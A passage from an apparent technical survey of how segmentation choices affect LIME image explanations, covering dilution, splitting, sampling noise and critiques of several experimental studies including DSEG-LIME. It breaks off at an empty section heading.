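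With the segments {1,2} and {3,4}, the averages are 2 and 1. The second segment fits exactly, but the first leaves an error of $(4 + 4)/4 = 2$, so R² is $1 - 2/4.5$, or about 0.56. Moving the boundary one pixel to the left gives {1} and {2,3,4}, with averages of 4 and 2/3. The error falls to 1/6 and R² rises to about 0.96. In this additive case, solving the joint problem means grouping pixels with similar contributions, regardless of their colours.

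LIME doesn't use such masks, because it shows or hides whole segments.

| Segments | R² when masks hide single pixels | Segment scores when masks hide whole segments | R² when masks hide whole segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4} | 0.56 | 4 and 2 | 1 |
| {1} and {2,3,4} | 0.96 | 4 and 2 | 1 |

Under whole-segment masks, the output is $4z_1 + 2z_2$ for both partitions. LIME gets the same four outputs, the same two scores and a perfect fit with either partition, so its results cannot be used to tell which one is worse. The difference appears only when a mask hides part of the segment {1,2}. Hiding pixel 1 alone lowers the output by 4, and hiding pixel 2 alone does not change it.

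Real classifiers are not additive, and hiding a single pixel rarely changes their output much, so a practical version of this test would hide small patches instead. Measuring how much is lost on real networks by fixing segments before scoring would require experiments that change only the segmentation.

### What a segment's score adds up

In Garreau and Mardaoui's formula for linear classifiers, a segment's score is the sum of each pixel's coefficient times its difference from the baseline. Irrelevant pixels add nothing to this sum, but they enlarge the area that carries the score. Pixels with opposite effects cancel, so a segment whose two halves contribute +3 and −3 scores 0, the same as a segment the classifier ignores.

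With the mean-colour baseline, a segment scores exactly zero if a linear classifier has the same coefficient at every pixel in it, because the pixels' differences from their mean add up to zero. This is true however large the coefficient is and however much texture the segment has. Switching from LIME to KernelSHAP with the same segments and baseline would not help, since the Shapley value for a linear classifier is the same sum of weighted differences.

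Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for any two models, LIME's scores for their sum approach the sum of their separate scores as the number of samples grows. Suppose that one term in a classifier's output depends on a bird and another on the branch beneath it. If the bird and branch lie in one segment, that segment's score combines the two effects, and taking more samples will not separate them.

For smooth non-linear models, they replaced the classifier with a linear approximation that uses the gradient averaged along a straight line from the original image to the baseline. They averaged because the gradient at a single point can be close to zero when a network is very confident. Multiplying each pixel's averaged gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline gives integrated gradients, an existing white-box attribution method. If the approximation is good, LIME's score for a segment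 should be close to the sum of the integrated gradients inside it.

To test this, they compared the five highest-scoring segments from each method on 1,000 images per network, using the Jaccard index (the number of segments in both lists divided by the number in either). The index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 35% accuracy, 0.71 for a 12-layer network on the same small images, and between 0.35 and 0.43 for three large networks on full-size photographs. Choosing segments at random would give about 0.05. At an index of 0.35, the lists typically share two or three of their five segments, and the scores differed more than the lists did. So LIME is described very well as "a sum of pixel effects" on a tiny network, but only roughly on a deep one. This description fails for random forests, whose gradients are zero.

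The effect of kernel width also suggests that deep networks behave differently from linear classifiers. The width does not affect the limit for a linear classifier, but slides from a 2022 talk by Garreau and Mardaoui show a segment whose score for InceptionV3 changes sign as the width varies.

### Dilution, splitting and sampling noise

Badly chosen segments can cause three separate errors, and reducing one of them may make another worse.

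**Dilution** happens when a segment mixes relevant and irrelevant pixels, as {1,2} does above. Superpixel algorithms group pixels by appearance, so two objects of similar colour can end up in one segment. *LIMEcraft* (2021) describes this as especially visible in medical images and in pictures with many overlapping objects. Dilution is severe in large images. Danese and colleagues divide an 8,192 by 8,192 pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid, so each patch is 512 pixels across and a target 16 pixels across fills only about a thousandth of a patch.

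**Splitting** happens when a boundary divides evidence that works only as a whole. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a shape detector, which outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape lies across $p$ segments and the baseline is black. Hiding any of these segments makes the output 0. When a given segment is visible, the output is 1 only if the other $p - 1$ are visible too, which has probability $1/2^{p-1}$. When LIME's kernel is very wide, each segment's score equals that probability. If the shape lies across two segments, both score 1/2, even if one contains only a sliver of it.

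The Shapley value also divides the credit equally, but its total stays at 1. The table compares the two and gives the R² of LIME's fit, which equals $p/(2^p - 1)$ when all masks have equal weight.

| Segments containing part of the shape | LIME score for each | Shapley value for each | R² of LIME's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.16 |

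Unlike dilution, splitting lowers LIME's own R². But a low R² only suggests splitting, because evidence in two separate objects can interact in the same way even when the segment boundaries are correct.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, deliberately split a fish between segments in a photograph of several goldfish. When each fish had its own polygon, the scores ranked the fish by how strongly the classifier recognised them. Adding an edge through the highest-scoring fish lowered its score, and the second-ranked fish moved to first. Each polygon was visible in 12.5% of the masks, so an undivided fish was fully visible in one mask out of eight, but a fish cut in two was fully visible in only one out of 64. This is a single hand-made example, but the classifier and the photograph stayed the same throughout.

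The joint objective $E(P, w)$ fixes dilution but not splitting. Its surrogate adds up the contributions of separate pixels, so under pixel-level masks it can't represent an all-or-nothing effect of a group of pixels, whatever the partition. Such an effect needs a term that switches on only when the whole group is visible. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) analysed explanations built from such terms. They proved that if the target function is a sum of $m$ products of features, then $m$ groups are enough to predict, with zero error, the effect of inserting or deleting any set of features. The groups must match the products, and they can overlap, which LIME's segments can't.

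You et al. also computed lower bounds on the error when every feature has its own score, and these bounds grew exponentially with the number of features, $d$. They are weaker evidence against individual scores than they appear, because they add up the error over all $2^d$ subsets. In their example with two overlapping products, giving every feature a score of zero has a total insertion error of $2 \cdot 2^{d/3}$, so the average error per subset shrinks towards zero as $d$ grows. The zero-error result is the stronger argument for grouping.

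**Sampling noise** becomes large relative to the scores when there are too many segments. When masks have equal weight and far outnumber the segments, the random error in each LIME score has a standard deviation of about $2\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of masks and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the linear fit's residuals. Adding segments hardly changes this error but shrinks the scores. With $N = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the error is about 0.006. If the evidence is spread evenly and totals 1, each of 50 segments scores 0.02, about three times the error, while each of 200 segments scores 0.005, less than the error. With 200 segments, restoring the original ratio would take 16 times as many forward passes.

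In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) used LIME to explain a classifier's output for one photograph of a hyena, with 50, 100, 150 and 200 segments and 1,000 samples each time. With 50 segments, the important ones stood out. As the number of segments rose, the classifier's outputs covered a narrower range, and the scores became small and nearly uniform. One cause is that LIME's sampling leaves about half the segments visible in nearly every masked image. The standard deviation of the visible share falls from 7 percentage points with 50 segments to 3.5 with 200, so the masked images become more alike.

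However, they averaged the results over ten runs, so random error is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also used the mean-colour baseline. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, point out that smaller segments tend to be more even in colour, so filling them with their mean hides less. In their example, a classifier labelled a photograph "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. The probability was still 77% when all segments but one were filled with their mean colour, but fell to 9% when black was used instead. The baseline therefore probably causes part of the flattening in the hyena example.

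A narrow kernel adds to the noise. According to *GLIME* (2023), it gives most of LIME's samples negligible weight, so the ridge penalty dominates the fit and the scores converge slowly. *GLIME* instead samples masks near the original image more often, rather than giving them more weight, and converges to the same limit much faster. Such sampling reduces the noise but not the dilution or splitting.

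### Reasons to fix the segments anyway

The most practical reason to fix segments first is that it requires fewer classifier runs. A joint method can try many partitions on one stored set of outputs without running the classifier again, but those outputs must come from masks finer than the final segments. Finer units have smaller effects, so by the formula above, the method needs more masks to measure them.

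Fixed segments also let users compare explanations across classes. One set of masked images provides outputs for every class, so a user can check whether the fretboard matters more for "electric guitar" or "acoustic guitar". If a method draws new regions for each class, the explanations may have no segment in common.

It also matters whether a person can recognise the units. Sokol and Flach argue that the choice of units defines the question that an explanation answers. A radiologist who outlines a lesion and asks how much it matters has already chosen the right segment, even if other boundaries would give a higher R². This defence of fixing segments first is strongest for segments that a person drew or that match named objects. It is much weaker for Quickshift's superpixels, which Sokol and Flach acknowledge may mean nothing to a human reader.

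Overfitting seems to me the most serious of these concerns for joint methods. The classifier is deterministic, but whatever a linear surrogate can't represent acts like noise in the fit, and a search over an enormous number of partitions will find some that match this noise by chance. Masking artefacts cause a similar problem. If a black patch of a certain shape happens to raise the output for "cat", a joint search may choose that shape for that reason, whereas a fixed segment could have it only by accident. Choosing the regions on one set of masks and testing them on another guards against chance matches, but not against artefacts unless the second set also uses a different baseline.

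### Fixed segmentation, adaptive refinement and joint learning

In fixed segmentation, the method chooses $P$ before it computes any score and never revises it. A better segmentation algorithm can reduce both dilution and splitting, but the segmentation is still fixed if the classifier's responses do not influence the boundaries.

Adaptive refinement starts with a few large regions, scores them, and uses the scores to decide which region to divide next. On the four pixels above, it would start with {1,2} and {3,4}, find scores of 4 and 2, and divide {1,2}. The three resulting segments fit exactly. But if the contributions are 3, −3, 1 and 1, {1,2} scores 0 and {3,4} scores 2. A method that divides the region with the largest score will then divide {3,4}, which doesn't improve the fit, and finish with an R² of 0.10 under pixel-level masks. The partition {1}, {2}, {3,4} also has three segments,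 but its R² is 1. Danese and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk in their refinement method, which assumes that a region needs no further division if removing it barely changes the output. That assumption can also fail when the image contains redundant evidence.

Joint learning chooses regions and scores to improve the same objective, but it doesn't have to change both at once. A method could alternate between fitting the scores with the regions fixed and moving pixels between regions with the scores fixed, provided that each step lowers $E(P, w)$ or whatever objective it uses. It could also be greedy, as decision trees are. For tabular data, Sokol and Flach recommend decision trees over a linear model on preset bins because a tree chooses its own cut-points while fitting the black box's predictions. Like adaptive refinement, a tree only divides regions, but it chooses each division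 for its effect on the fit rather than for the size of a score.

Learning regions and scores together doesn't by itself make a method model-agnostic. You et al. train one module to choose groups of features and another to weight them, while the existing network between them stays frozen. The weighted sum becomes the prediction, so the scores exactly explain this combined model, not the original network's output on the full image. Training also requires gradients through the frozen network, which a user with only black-box access can't compute.

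## Experiments that change only the segmentation

Several studies have varied the segments while keeping the classifier and scoring method the same. Few of them strictly change only the segmentation, because a different algorithm usually changes the number of segments as well as their shapes, and some segmentations omit part of the image.

### Scanned documents

In September 2026, Telnoff and colleagues compared nine segmentations for LIME on scanned documents. They trained ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, which has 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. They then explained the network's outputs for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories with similar layouts that it often confused.

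On a printed page, SLIC and Quickshift tend to break up words and tables. The main alternative was to use the boxes that text-recognition software draws around each piece of text as segments. The others were a plain 4×4 grid and several combinations that kept the boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid.

All other LIME settings stayed fixed. Each mask hid each segment with probability 1/2, hidden segments became black, and the regression had no penalty. The kernel's weights vary by a factor of about four across typical masks regardless of the number of segments, so the kernel affects coarse and fine segmentations similarly. The average results follow.

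| Segments | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
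| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone beat both superpixel algorithms on every measure. Telnoff and colleagues conclude that segments should follow the structure of the document, but much of the table also fits the simpler explanation that fewer segments do better. They count the plain 16-segment grid as "document-aware", although it ignores what is on the page and cuts through text. This grid beat both superpixel algorithms on consistency, R² and insertion. Making the grid around the same text boxes finer lowered consistency at every step, and with the 10×10 grid the text boxes did about as well as SLIC on all four measures.

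Text boxes alone also leave the background between them out of the segmentation. When Telnoff and colleagues added it as one more segment, insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359. Insertion amounts to deletion in reverse order, so these scores mean that hiding the lowest-ranked segments first lowered the output faster than hiding the highest-ranked ones first. Both superpixel algorithms cover the whole page, so comparing them with text boxes alone changes the shape of the segments, their number and whether LIME ever hides the background.

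The same reasoning applies to Quickshift, whose insertion and deletion areas are almost equal (0.080 and 0.073). Its ranking hardly affected how fast the output fell, so its low deletion area isn't evidence of a good explanation. Its R² may also be inflated by overfitting. Fitting $d$ coefficients to $N$ samples of pure noise gives an R² of about $d/N$ on those samples, so 300 segments and 1,000 masks would give about 0.3 from noise alone. Overfitting would also explain why Quickshift had the lowest consistency.

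Some statements in the paper's text disagree with its table. The text gives the plain grid's deletion area as 0.389, while the table gives 0.126, and it cites the 0.389 as evidence that coarse grids mix predictive content with background. It also swaps the deletion areas of SLIC and Quickshift. It describes document-aware segmentations as having substantially higher R² than superpixels, but four of the seven (the text boxes with a 4×4 or finer grid) have a lower R² than Quickshift.

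### The identification codes

The pages in RVL-CDIP come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and 92% carry an identification code from that litigation. The code reflects a page's position in the original archive, and that position correlates with the page's category. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) found that a classifier given only features of the codes was right on 69% of pages, compared with about 6% for random guessing among 16 equally sized categories.

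To measure how much ordinary classifiers rely on the codes, they erased the codes from the test pages. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.7%. When they also trained it on pages without codes, it reached 90.2%, so the pages still contained most of the information it needed. Most models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP did slightly better without the codes, which also suggests that erasing them did not make the pages harder. The image models lost far more accuracy on pages with doubtful labels: 11.6 to 18.3 percentage points on the 3,553 test pages whose category was unclear, mixed or unidentifiable, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest.

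A good explanation of such a network should therefore highlight the code on some pages but not on most. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC segments, LIME ranked the code in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and its worst was 71.

Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to dilution, because the code is small and SLIC merges it with the paper around it. On the 10 pages where the code ranked outside the top five, its ranks are consistent with a complete loss of the signal. If SLIC produced a little over 70 segments per page, chance would also give a code outside the top five an average rank of 39. But the code ranked in the top five on 5 of the 15 pages, well above the one or so expected by chance, so SLIC did sometimes pick it up. In one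 of their examples, the code stretched across several SLIC segments and still received a noticeable score.

This is the most practically useful result in the paper, since it concerns a real shortcut that an auditor would want to find. However, the 15 pages are the ones on which text boxes succeeded, so the comparison could only favour text boxes. A fairer count would include any pages where SLIC ranked the code first and text boxes did not. The test also assumes that the network relied on the code on those 15 pages. Larson and Leach's results make this plausible for some pages but can't confirm it for a particular one. Erasing the code from each page and recording the drop in output would show whether it did, and takes only one forward pass per page.

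### Segmentation compared with the other settings

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, ran a much larger experiment on photographs and kept the number of segments nearly constant. They divided each image with either a 7×7 grid or SLIC started from 49 centres. They combined the two segmentations with four ways of choosing masks, three sample sizes and five formulas for turning outputs into scores, which made over 300 pipelines. They tested these on three networks and 1,000 images, using close to a billion forward passes.

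Their masks have soft edges. A hidden segment fades to a fixed mean colour near its centre and stays closer to the original near its border. The same masks can also give each pixel its own score,

$$w_p = \frac{\sum_s w_s\,M_s(p)}{\sum_s M_s(p)},$$

where $w_s$ is the score of segment $s$ and $M_s(p)$ is how strongly the mask for that segment covers pixel $p$. A pixel near a border thus gets a mixture of the scores on both sides. This doesn't move the boundary, but it makes a slightly misplaced one less costly.

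The measure was symmetric relevance gain (SRG), the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. The table gives average SRG in percent for four of the formulas. Prediction difference analysis (PDA) is the original output minus the average output when a segment is hidden, and the RISE formula is the average output when the segment is visible.

| Formula | Grid, one score per segment | SLIC, one score per segment | Grid, one score per pixel | SLIC, one score per pixel |
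|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| LIME | 15.0 | 17.4 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 14.6 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| RISE | 15.8 | 18.0 | 17.8 | 18.8 |

With one score per segment, replacing the grid with SLIC added 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the four formulas differed by about 1 point on the same segments. This supports the paper's claim that segmentation matters more than the choice of attribution method. But with one score per pixel, SLIC added only 1.0 to 1.6 points and the formulas differed by 1.2 or 1.3, so segmentation mattered about as much as the formula.

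The averages also understate how much the formulas can differ, because each covers eight combinations of sampling method and sample size, and in three of them all four formulas do equally well. In one of the three, segments are hidden one at a time, so the formulas must produce the same ranking. With 50 random masks, however, PDA and RISE scored 16.0, while LIME and KernelSHAP scored only 6.8. The likely cause is overfitting, because a linear fit to 49 segments has 50 coefficients, including the intercept, and only 50 outputs to fit.

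The number of masks had a larger effect than the segmentation or attribution method. For LIME with random masks, SRG rose from 6.8 with 50 masks to 24.1 with 400, and to 25.8 with several thousand. Masks that hide almost everything or almost nothing did worse than random ones when 400 were used, even for KernelSHAP (17.3 against 22.3), which gives such masks the most weight. Someone who has used only 50 masks would probably gain more from adding masks than from improving the segmentation.

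The title's claim about smoothing is narrower than it sounds, because every pipeline used soft masks and so the experiment doesn't compare soft edges with hard ones. The two kinds of smoothing tried on the grid gave nearly identical results, and the benefit came from scoring pixels separately. Because the study used only two segmentations, it can't show whether an advantage is specific to SLIC or shared by almost any method that follows visible edges. Pihlgren and Främling caution that a high SRG may not mean that an explanation is useful to people.

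### Four algorithms with about 100 segments each

*MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) compares four segmentation algorithms while keeping the number of segments at about 100. It searches for sets of segments that preserve the classifier's original output when everything else is black, rather than scoring segments one by one. An evolutionary algorithm combines and mutates candidate sets, favouring those that change the output little and contain few segments. It returns a range of solutions, from small sets that change the output a lot to large ones that barely change it.

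The segmentation algorithms included SLIC, Felzenszwalb's, watershed and Voronoi. Watershed treats edge strength as height in a landscape and floods it from the low points, so that segments meet along strong edges. Voronoi segmentation divides the image into cells by distance alone, without using the image's content, which makes it a useful control. The classifiers were two DenseNet121 models, one for blood cells and one for skin lesions, with 50 test images each. Every search used 2,500 forward passes.

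Chowdhury and Dubey summarise each range of solutions by its hypervolume. A single set that keeps a fraction $s$ of the segments and changes the output by $c$ has hypervolume $(1-s)(1-c)$, the area of a rectangle with sides $1-s$ and $1-c$. The hypervolume of several sets is the area their rectangles together cover. The ideal value is 1.

| Segmentation | Blood cells | Skin lesions | Skin lesions not classified as moles |
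|---|---|---|---|
| SLIC | 0.512 | 0.933 | 0.772 |
| Voronoi | 0.554 | 0.923 | 0.741 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.669 | 0.933 | 0.769 |
| Watershed | 0.675 | 0.939 | 0.789 |

Watershed's apparent advantage over SLIC on blood cells may be due to differences in segment size, as Chowdhury and Dubey acknowledge. $s$ is a fraction of the number of segments, not of the image's area, and Watershed and Felzenszwalb's algorithm produce segments of very unequal size. In the examples the paper shows, the solutions had fewer segments but covered more of the image. Comparing Voronoi with SLIC is safer because both produce segments of fairly even size. The Voronoi cells, which ignore the image, did slightly better than SLIC on blood cells and slightly worse on lesions. The paper's significance tests compare its search with LIME, not one segmentation with another.

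The second column hardly distinguishes the algorithms because the classifier predicted that 38 of the 50 lesions were ordinary moles. It kept nearly full confidence in that class when only about 1% of the image remained, so an almost black image was apparently enough for that prediction. Any segmentation does well on these 38 images, so the third column, which covers the other 12, is more informative, though the sample is tiny.

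Chowdhury and Dubey also ran LIME on the same segments and kept its five highest-scoring ones. On blood cells, showing only those five changed the output by more than 0.9 in 76 to 80% of images. In a skin-lesion example, showing only the five segments lowered the classifier's confidence from 0.99 to almost zero, while a set with 36% of the segments gave a confidence of 0.69. That set included surrounding skin and parts of the image border, which suggests the classifier's confidence depends on more than the lesion.

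LIME's scores could be right despite these results, because its masks hide only about half of the segments. With 100 segments, a mask that shows just five is nine standard deviations from the average, so LIME would practically never sample one, and its five best segments needn't be sufficient on their own. Segmentation also affected this test. On the 12 lesions not classified as moles, LIME's hypervolume was 0.258 with Voronoi cells and 0.499 with Watershed. LIME kept five segments in both cases, but five Watershed segments can cover much more of the image.

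### Squares and superpixels of the same size

*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, July 2026) compares square patches 8, 32 or 128 pixels wide with SLIC superpixels of similar size. The model detects floods in satellite radar images by labelling each pixel as water or background, so it is not an image classifier in the usual sense. Schlegel and Hänsch replaced one patch at a time and recorded the average change in water probability across the predicted water outside that patch.

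Squares and superpixels of about the same size received scores in the same range. Smaller patches received lower scores, which is unsurprising because a 128-pixel square covers a sixteenth of the image and an 8-pixel square covers about 1/4,000. Shape affected the scores where patches mixed water and land. For example, a narrow branch of a river scored differently in a large square than in a superpixel that followed its banks. Schlegel and Hänsch found that superpixels gave clearer maps, particularly when they were about the size of the features in the image.

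The evidence for this is a visual comparison of maps for ten example images, using the replacement value that made differences between shapes easiest to see. The deletion test, on 44 images, compared only replacement values and used square patches throughout. Superpixels would follow a riverbank whatever the model had learned, so a map that follows the bank looks more precise even if the model doesn't use that boundary.

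The comparison of replacement values shows that the effect of segment size depends on the baseline. Replacing a patch with the darkest value in the image, which resembles water on radar, gave land higher scores than water in most scenes. Replacing it with the average value for land made water count towards the prediction in some scenes and against it in others. Shuffling the pixels within a patch left large uniform areas almost unchanged but destroyed any river narrower than the patch, so the river's score depended on how wide the patch was relative to the river. With the same model and patches, an experiment on patch size would give different results with shuffling than with a constant value.

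### Two earlier tests

Researchers have known for some years that LIME's explanations depend on its segments. In *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 to recognise malaria in photographs of blood cells. They took 85 infected cells that the network classified correctly, marked the sign of infection by hand, and used the Jaccard index (IoU) to measure how well LIME's top segment matched the mark.

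| Segmentation | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, LIME's default | 0.523 |
| Felzenszwalb, tuned | 0.856 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 |
| SLIC, tuned | 0.964 |
| Compact Watershed, tuned | 0.979 |

Tuning Quickshift's settings raised its score by 0.37, three times the gap between the best and worst tuned algorithms. The settings therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and Quickshift's defaults were poor for these images. However, Schallner and colleagues tuned each algorithm to maximise the same index they report, so the tuned scores are probably too high for new images. An average of 0.979 would also require a superpixel to match a hand-drawn outline almost pixel for pixel. The calculation may have counted agreement on the background as well, in which case a small segment would score well almost anywhere in the image. Even a genuine match would only show that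 the segment agrees with a person's outline, which doesn't establish fidelity to the network.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, avoided that last problem by setting a network's weights by hand, so they knew how it reached its answers. The network counts the pixels of each of several colours and picks the most common colour. The test images contained four coloured patches on a dark background. Every pixel of the winning colour counts for the answer, every pixel of the other three colours counts against it, and the background has no effect. They scored each explanation with F1, which combines the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels (precision) with the share of the relevant evidence that it captures (recall).

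With Felzenszwalb's algorithm, LIME failed to reach an F1 of 0.5. With Quickshift it reached 0.5 but not 0.6, and with masks from SAM it reached both. This is good evidence that segmentation alone can decide whether LIME passes a test with known evidence, but it is less clear how far the result carries over to other images. Zhang and colleagues turned about half of the pixels in each patch back to the background colour at random. The resulting speckled patches are harder for an algorithm that groups pixels by local colour than for one that recognises whole shapes. Even a segment that covers a patch exactly contains about as many irrelevant pixels as relevant ones, so its precision is about 0.5 and its F1 can't exceed about 0.67. The thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 were therefore close to the best score possible with one segment per patch.

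### Separating shape from number and size

Changing the segmentation can clearly change which evidence LIME finds, as it did with the identification codes and the hand-built network. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from better boundaries, because the largest differences appeared when the number of segments, their size or their coverage of the image also changed. Pihlgren and Främling controlled the number of segments best and applied the same pixel-based test to both segmentations, and found an average gain of 1 to 3 points for most formulas. An average over 1,000 ordinary photographs could still hide large losses on images where the evidence is small, such as a page with a code in the corner.

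The measures add some uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their match with the known evidence, and again by insertion and deletion. The insertion ranking had a correlation of 0.42 with the ranking by known evidence, and the deletion ranking 0.61. These correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47 when they made the network respond unpredictably to colours it was not designed for. So if one segmentation creates more unnatural masked images than another, part of the difference in their scores may come from that.

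To isolate the effect of the boundaries, one could explain each image twice, once with its own superpixels and once with those of another image. The second set would have a realistic number, size and shape of segments, but its boundaries would be unrelated to the image being explained. If both sets did equally well, following visible edges would have contributed nothing. Voronoi cells are only a partial control because, although they also ignore the image, they have simpler shapes than most superpixels.

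These comparisons don't measure everything an explanation loses when the segments are fixed first. If SLIC beats a grid with the same number of segments, the grid lost at least that difference by the measure used, but the best possible partition might be far better than both. Choosing among a handful of segmentations by how well each fits the classifier's outputs would already be a crude form of joint learning. Schallner and colleagues tuned their superpixels in a similar way, but to fit a person's marks rather than the classifier's outputs.

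## DSEG-LIME: better segments chosen in advance

Dilution and splitting could be reasons to find better segments rather than to learn segments and scores together. A large segmentation network can outline whole objects without running the classifier, so every forward pass of the classifier can be used for scoring. It also produces few segments. With 21 segments, 256 masks and the residuals assumed earlier (σ = 0.1), the random error in each LIME score is about 0.0125. Evidence spread evenly over the segments would give each a score of about 0.048, nearly four times the error. The boundaries don't depend on the classifier's outputs, so they can't overfit them. A two-step method can also adopt a better segmenter when one appears, such as Carion and colleagues' SAM 3, without changing anything else.

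*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME (data-driven segmentation LIME), which replaces LIME's superpixels with segments from SAM or a similar network and leaves the sampling and regression unchanged.

### A car and its wheels

DSEG-LIME first has to resolve the overlaps and gaps in SAM's masks. Take an invented street photograph for which SAM returns these masks.

| Mask | Pixels | Share of the mask that lies inside the car mask |
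|---|---|---|
| Road | 25,000 | 0 |
| Car | 20,000 | 1 |
| Windscreen | 2,000 | 1 |
| Front wheel | 1,500 | 0.96 |
| Rear wheel | 1,500 | 0.96 |
| Door handle | 150 | 1 |

DSEG-LIME drops every mask smaller than 500 pixels, which removes the door handle. For each remaining pair of masks, it computes

$$\text{overlap}(s_1, s_2) = \frac{|s_1 \cap s_2|}{|s_2|},$$

the share of $s_2$ that lies inside $s_1$. If this exceeds a threshold, $s_2$ becomes a part of $s_1$. The wheels and windscreen therefore become parts of the car. The car doesn't become part of a wheel, because only 7% of the car mask lies inside one.

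At depth one, the default, LIME receives only the top level of this hierarchy, the car and the road. Any area without a mask joins the nearest segment. LIME gives the car a single score and does not score the wheels separately.

For more detail, a user can choose depth two, where DSEG-LIME divides the highest-scoring segments from the first round into their parts and runs LIME again. The wheels now get scores, but the bodywork between the parts has no mask of its own. Gap filling assigns it to the nearest part, so a door panel may join a wheel, and a high score for the "wheel" may come from the door. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the road remains a segment in the second round. It does in the text, but the pseudocode keeps only the parts of the selected objects, in which case gap filling would attach the road to the car's parts as well.

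In one of Knab and colleagues' examples, EfficientNetB4 classified a photograph as "airliner" with a probability of 0.86. The explanation highlighted the whole aircraft at depth one and its body at depth two. For a banana, which had no separate parts, the explanation was the same at both depths.

Depth two is a form of adaptive refinement and has the same risk of missing effects that cancel out, but it can only split segments along boundaries SAM has already found. The main experiments use depth one, which is ordinary fixed segmentation.

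### Results on 100 images

In the main experiment, Knab and colleagues explained EfficientNetB4's predictions for 97 real and three generated images. They compared SAM with SLIC, Quickshift, Felzenszwalb's algorithm and Watershed, and tuned all four to produce about as many segments as SAM, a useful control that many comparisons lack. They combined each segmentation with the original LIME and three variants: GLIME, SLIME (which estimates how many masks a stable explanation needs) and BayLIME (which uses Bayesian regression). Every run used 256 masks and filled hidden segments with their mean colour. An explanation consisted of up to three segments whose scores were well above the average.

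They repeated the experiment on three other classifiers. The table gives the original LIME's results as numbers of images out of 100. "Class changed" means that hiding the highlighted segments changed the predicted class, and "class kept" means that those segments were enough to preserve it.

| Classifier | Class changed, SAM | Class changed, SLIC | Class kept, SAM | Class kept, SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
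| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 77 | 74 |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 48 | 42 |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 37 | 27 |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 46 | 43 |

SAM did better than SLIC in all eight comparisons, but its lead on the first test fell from 33 images with EfficientNetB4 to three with ConvNeXt. The LIME variant made little difference to the results of this test. With EfficientNetB4, the four variants differed by at most two images for any given segmentation, probably because 256 masks leave little sampling noise when there are only about 21 segments.

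SAM's explanations also scored 0.17 on the paper's compactness measure, which appears to be the share of the image highlighted, compared with 0.15 for SLIC and 0.12 for the other three. Hiding a larger area is more likely to change the class, but the small difference from SLIC is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 images. A more likely reason is that SAM often puts a whole animal in one segment, while SLIC divides it among several, and an explanation can include at most three segments. The test therefore favours segments that contain the whole object, even if the classifier uses only a small part of it.

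DSEG-LIME did worse than other segmentations in some comparisons. Watershed's highlighted segments preserved EfficientNetB4's prediction in 79 images, against 77 for SAM's. Another test removes segments in order of score until the class changes, and lower values are better. With the original LIME, SAM's value was 1.12, compared with 0.81 for SLIC and 0.79 for Watershed. With the other three variants, SAM's value was between 0.44 and 0.50, while the other segmentations' values hardly changed. This drop occurred with all four classifiers, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the paper doesn't explain it. The measure can't be the deletion area defined earlier, because some values are above 1, and that area can't exceed 1 when the output is a probability.

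DSEG-LIME gave weaker results at depth two. Its explanations preserved the class in 63 images, compared with 74 for SLIC, and changed it in 45, compared with 39. Repeated runs also varied more than at depth one. Its average time per image rose from 28.5 to 47.6 seconds because LIME has to run twice. At depth one, SLIC took 16.1 seconds and Quickshift 28.6.

SAM can also fail completely. It returned a photograph of a well-camouflaged hermit crab on sand as a single segment, so LIME could not locate any evidence within the image. SLIC's segments at least allowed a partial explanation. Knab and colleagues warn that older segmentation algorithms may do better when finding meaningful regions requires specialist knowledge.

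### What the user study measured

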